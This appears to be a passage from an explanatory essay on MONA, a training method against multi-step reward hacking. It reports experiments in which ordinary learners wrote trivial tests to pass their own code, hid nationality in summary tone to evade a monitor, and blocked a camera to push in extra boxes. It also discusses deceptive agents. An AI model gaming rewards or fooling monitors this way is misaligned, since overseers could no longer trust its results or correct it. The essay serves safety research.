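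In a multi-step hack, an agent takes the first step to get a reward later. An agent that ignores later rewards has no reason to take that step.

### Two training objectives

At step i, an ordinary reinforcement learner chooses the action that maximizes the expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

up to the end of the task. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), the method that Farquhar and colleagues proposed in January 2025, replaces all the later rewards with one score:

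rᵢ + Aᵢ.

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward, and the approval Aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer gives this score without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A rater scores the tests, and the agent earns a reward when the program passes them. This table uses invented numbers and γ = 1.

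| Tests the agent writes | Score for the tests | Reward for the program | Ordinary return from writing the tests | MONA reward for writing the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

The MONA agent writes thorough tests because the rater slightly prefers them, whereas the ordinary learner writes trivial ones because they make the next step easier.

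Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of continuing with an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If the approval equals the value of continuing as some expert would, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But an optimal policy is only optimal for the given reward, which may be wrong. MONA would learn to hack the reward if the overseer scored each action by how much reward the best reward hacker could get afterwards.

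### The coding and loan experiments

The coding experiment had the same structure as the example. The researchers told the agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. The agent wrote ten tests for each problem. The researchers told a second copy of the model to rate whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. They trained the agent on 649 problems and ran each method ten times.

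After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner was hacking its reward. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it switched to programs that always returned the same value. The MONA agent sorted the list. It received less of the measured reward than the ordinary learner but did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen.

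In a second experiment, the agent summarized a loan application and then used only that summary to decide on the loan. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

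The ordinary learner scored higher than the MONA agent, which scored about 0.4. The ordinary learner had learned to describe applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone, which the monitor almost never penalized. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary learner's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

### Blocking the camera

The third experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. It was supposed to push in only one box, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. But the agent could earn nearly twice as much by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both.

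The researchers varied how many steps of reward the agent optimized. With perfect approval, an agent that optimized one step behaved as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. Random errors in the approval made the one-step agent less reliable, but even with large errors, some longer horizon let the agent do the task well without hacking. MONA also corrected an agent that had started out blocking the camera every time, so it can remove the hack as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

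The "perfect" approval came from a program that could already do the task as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with approval from a model trained on examples. One classifier estimated the chance of intended behaviour, another the chance of hacking, and the difference between the two estimates served as the reward.

| Training method | Blocked the camera and hacked | Behaved as intended |
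|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they aren't an independent replication. The third comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, while the original runs had about a million. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. The result therefore doesn't show whether learned approval is safe, but it shows that good approval may be hard to build.

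### Approval that depends on results

An overseer could judge a step more accurately by waiting to see how it turns out. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan experiment. They gave the agent's summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the result as the approval score. The agent went back to encoding nationality in the summary's tone, because this helped the copy guess correctly.

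Handing the judgement to a better forecaster can cause the same problem. If the overseer asked a prediction market how well a summary would work, traders might notice the hidden signal and predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was good.

The overseer therefore has to rely on its own understanding, which limits what the agent can learn. A MONA agent would probably never learn AlphaGo's surprising move, because the overseer wouldn't have seen its value in advance. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and correct.

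### Is the overseer doing the work?

In an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, podcast host Daniel Filan (2025) questioned what the coding experiment showed. Trivial tests are correct, so a rater that checked only correctness would give them full marks. In the example above, both kinds of test would then score 0.09, and the MONA agent would have no reason to prefer the thorough ones. Lindner said that the rater, although told to check correctness, probably also favoured broader tests. He called this somewhat intentional, because the rater was meant to represent a person who can't judge the tests perfectly but notices when they look odd. His team had not run the experiment with a reward for correctness alone.

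Lindner replied that the ordinary learner had the same rater and still hacked its reward. This is a good answer to the objection that the rater alone explains MONA's result. The rater's slight preference for good tests was enough to prevent hacking under MONA, but the later reward outweighed it under ordinary training. MONA still depends on that preference, though, and the experiment doesn't show that an overseer would have it in a harder task.

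Filan also raised an argument Richard Ngo made in 2020. An overseer who judges a step has to imagine where it leads, and an agent can learn to produce steps that make the imagined future look good. For example, an overseer might approve the first paragraph of an agent's book because the book seems likely to sell. If the overseer doesn't notice that the book is turning into propaganda, approving each paragraph rewards a harmful long-term plan.

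Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the agent's incentive to influence later states and rewards, but the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. They therefore recommend steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. Even then, a trained agent may find by chance a long-term hack whose first step looks good.

### Myopic training that produced far-sighted behaviour

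Setting the discount factor to 0 doesn't guarantee a myopic agent. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learning systems that can change the data they later receive. For example, a news recommender that tries to predict clicks can improve its accuracy by learning what its readers like or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

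In one test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current round's reward and subtracts 1 from the next round's. An agent with γ = 0 should therefore defect every time, and agents the researchers trained with a simple method almost always did.

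A further experiment added *population-based training*, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each agent still had γ = 0, but with large populations many of them learned to cooperate. An agent that usually cooperates has probably just cooperated, so it earns about 0 per round, while a habitual defector earns −0.5. Selection therefore favoured the cooperators, even though each agent's own training pushed it towards defection.

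Q-learning also failed, even though it has no selection step. It keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. An agent that tends to repeat its actions mostly receives 0 for cooperating twice in a row and −0.5 for defecting twice in a row, so its estimate for defection can end up no higher than its estimate for cooperation. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

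Krueger and colleagues proposed moving each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another agent gets the benefit of its cooperation. In most settings, this reduced cooperation to near the level seen with simple training, but in one setting cooperation still reached 20%. The method did not work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made readers' interests change faster and further.

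A similar effect could undo MONA. If a developer trained twenty MONA agents and kept the one with the highest profit after a year, this would favour any agent that happened to sacrifice early profit for later gains. To avoid this, the developer would also have to select agents by a short-term measure or by the overseer's approval.

### Does a myopic agent stay myopic?

Researchers on the AI Alignment Forum had discussed this question for several years before MONA. *Open Problems in Myopia*, by Hubinger and a co-author, considers an agent that imitates a human and cares only about the current step. Such an agent would never imitate badly now to make its task easier later, but it could still misunderstand the human. If it saw someone buy paperclips and concluded that people want as many as possible, its short horizon would not make it safe.

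The forum version of the post, *Open Problems with Myopia*, distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, in which the agent considers only the current step when deciding. Developers control the training, but safety depends on how the agent makes decisions. The main worry is a deceptive agent that behaves well during training so it can pursue other aims later. Such deception gives up reward now for reward later, so myopic cognition should in principle prevent it, but according to the post, caring only about the present step does not rule it out.

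*Partial Agency*, another forum post, describes how a system could give short-sighted answers on all its training examples while having longer-term aims. Training changes a system only when its behaviour reduces its reward, so training would not correct aims that do not affect the system's answers.

Designers also have a reason to expect myopia to last, because training usually changes a model in small steps, and a slightly longer horizon would not yet make deception worthwhile. If the longer horizon made the model's current answers even slightly worse, training would reverse it. This argument is weaker if the model already has long-term aims from earlier training, or if developers select models by their long-term results. The forum posts rely on reasoning rather than experiments, and the experiments by Krueger and colleagues involve very simple agents, so it is still unclear what would happen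 in a large model.

### Could an outsider lure a MONA agent?

In the supplier contract, how well a MONA agent is protected against the final charge depends on how far ahead the overseer looks. Suppose the approval score is the most the overseer thinks the agent can earn in the next few rounds. If the overseer looks four rounds beyond the current one, the agent makes the same choices as the k = 5 agent. It signs, leaves in round 1 and loses 2. With no approval score, it acts like the k = 1 agent and loses 9. If the overseer sees the whole contract, the agent refuses to sign.

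An ordinary learner could do better than its overseer. If it trained on the contract many times with γ = 1, the charge of 14 would count against its decision to sign, and it would learn to refuse even if nobody understood the terms. Under MONA, the charge affects only the reward for round 5, so the agent would keep signing until the overseer noticed the losses and began disapproving of the first step.

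This suggests that a MONA agent is easier than an ordinary learner to lure into a contract whose danger the overseer doesn't understand. Unlike the sellers in the auction models, a supplier wouldn't need to study how the agent learns. The supplier could write terms that appeal to the kind of person who gave the approval. But an ordinary learner is harder to lure only if its training included similar contracts.

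A MONA agent may also be harder to bribe. If an outsider offers it a large reward next month for leaking information today, MONA gives it no incentive to accept unless the overseer approves of accepting. The agent could still be influenced by an immediate payment that counted towards its reward.

Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Heath tested any of this, since no outsider tries to lure the agent in their experiments. The closest test was an auction game that Farquhar and colleagues reported as inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had the higher spending limit in half of them. The researchers expected ordinary learners to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA agents to bid up to their limits. The ordinary learners did try to cooperate, for example by opening with a bid of 0.0001 or 0.01 to signal whether their limit was high or low.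 But they never settled into taking turns at low prices, and both kinds of agent ended up bidding to their limits.

In a direct test, an experimenter could train both kinds of agent on the same contracts and then let a supplier choose when the charge falls due. The experimenter could vary how many rounds the overseer can see to measure how much of the agent's loss comes from the overseer's limited foresight.
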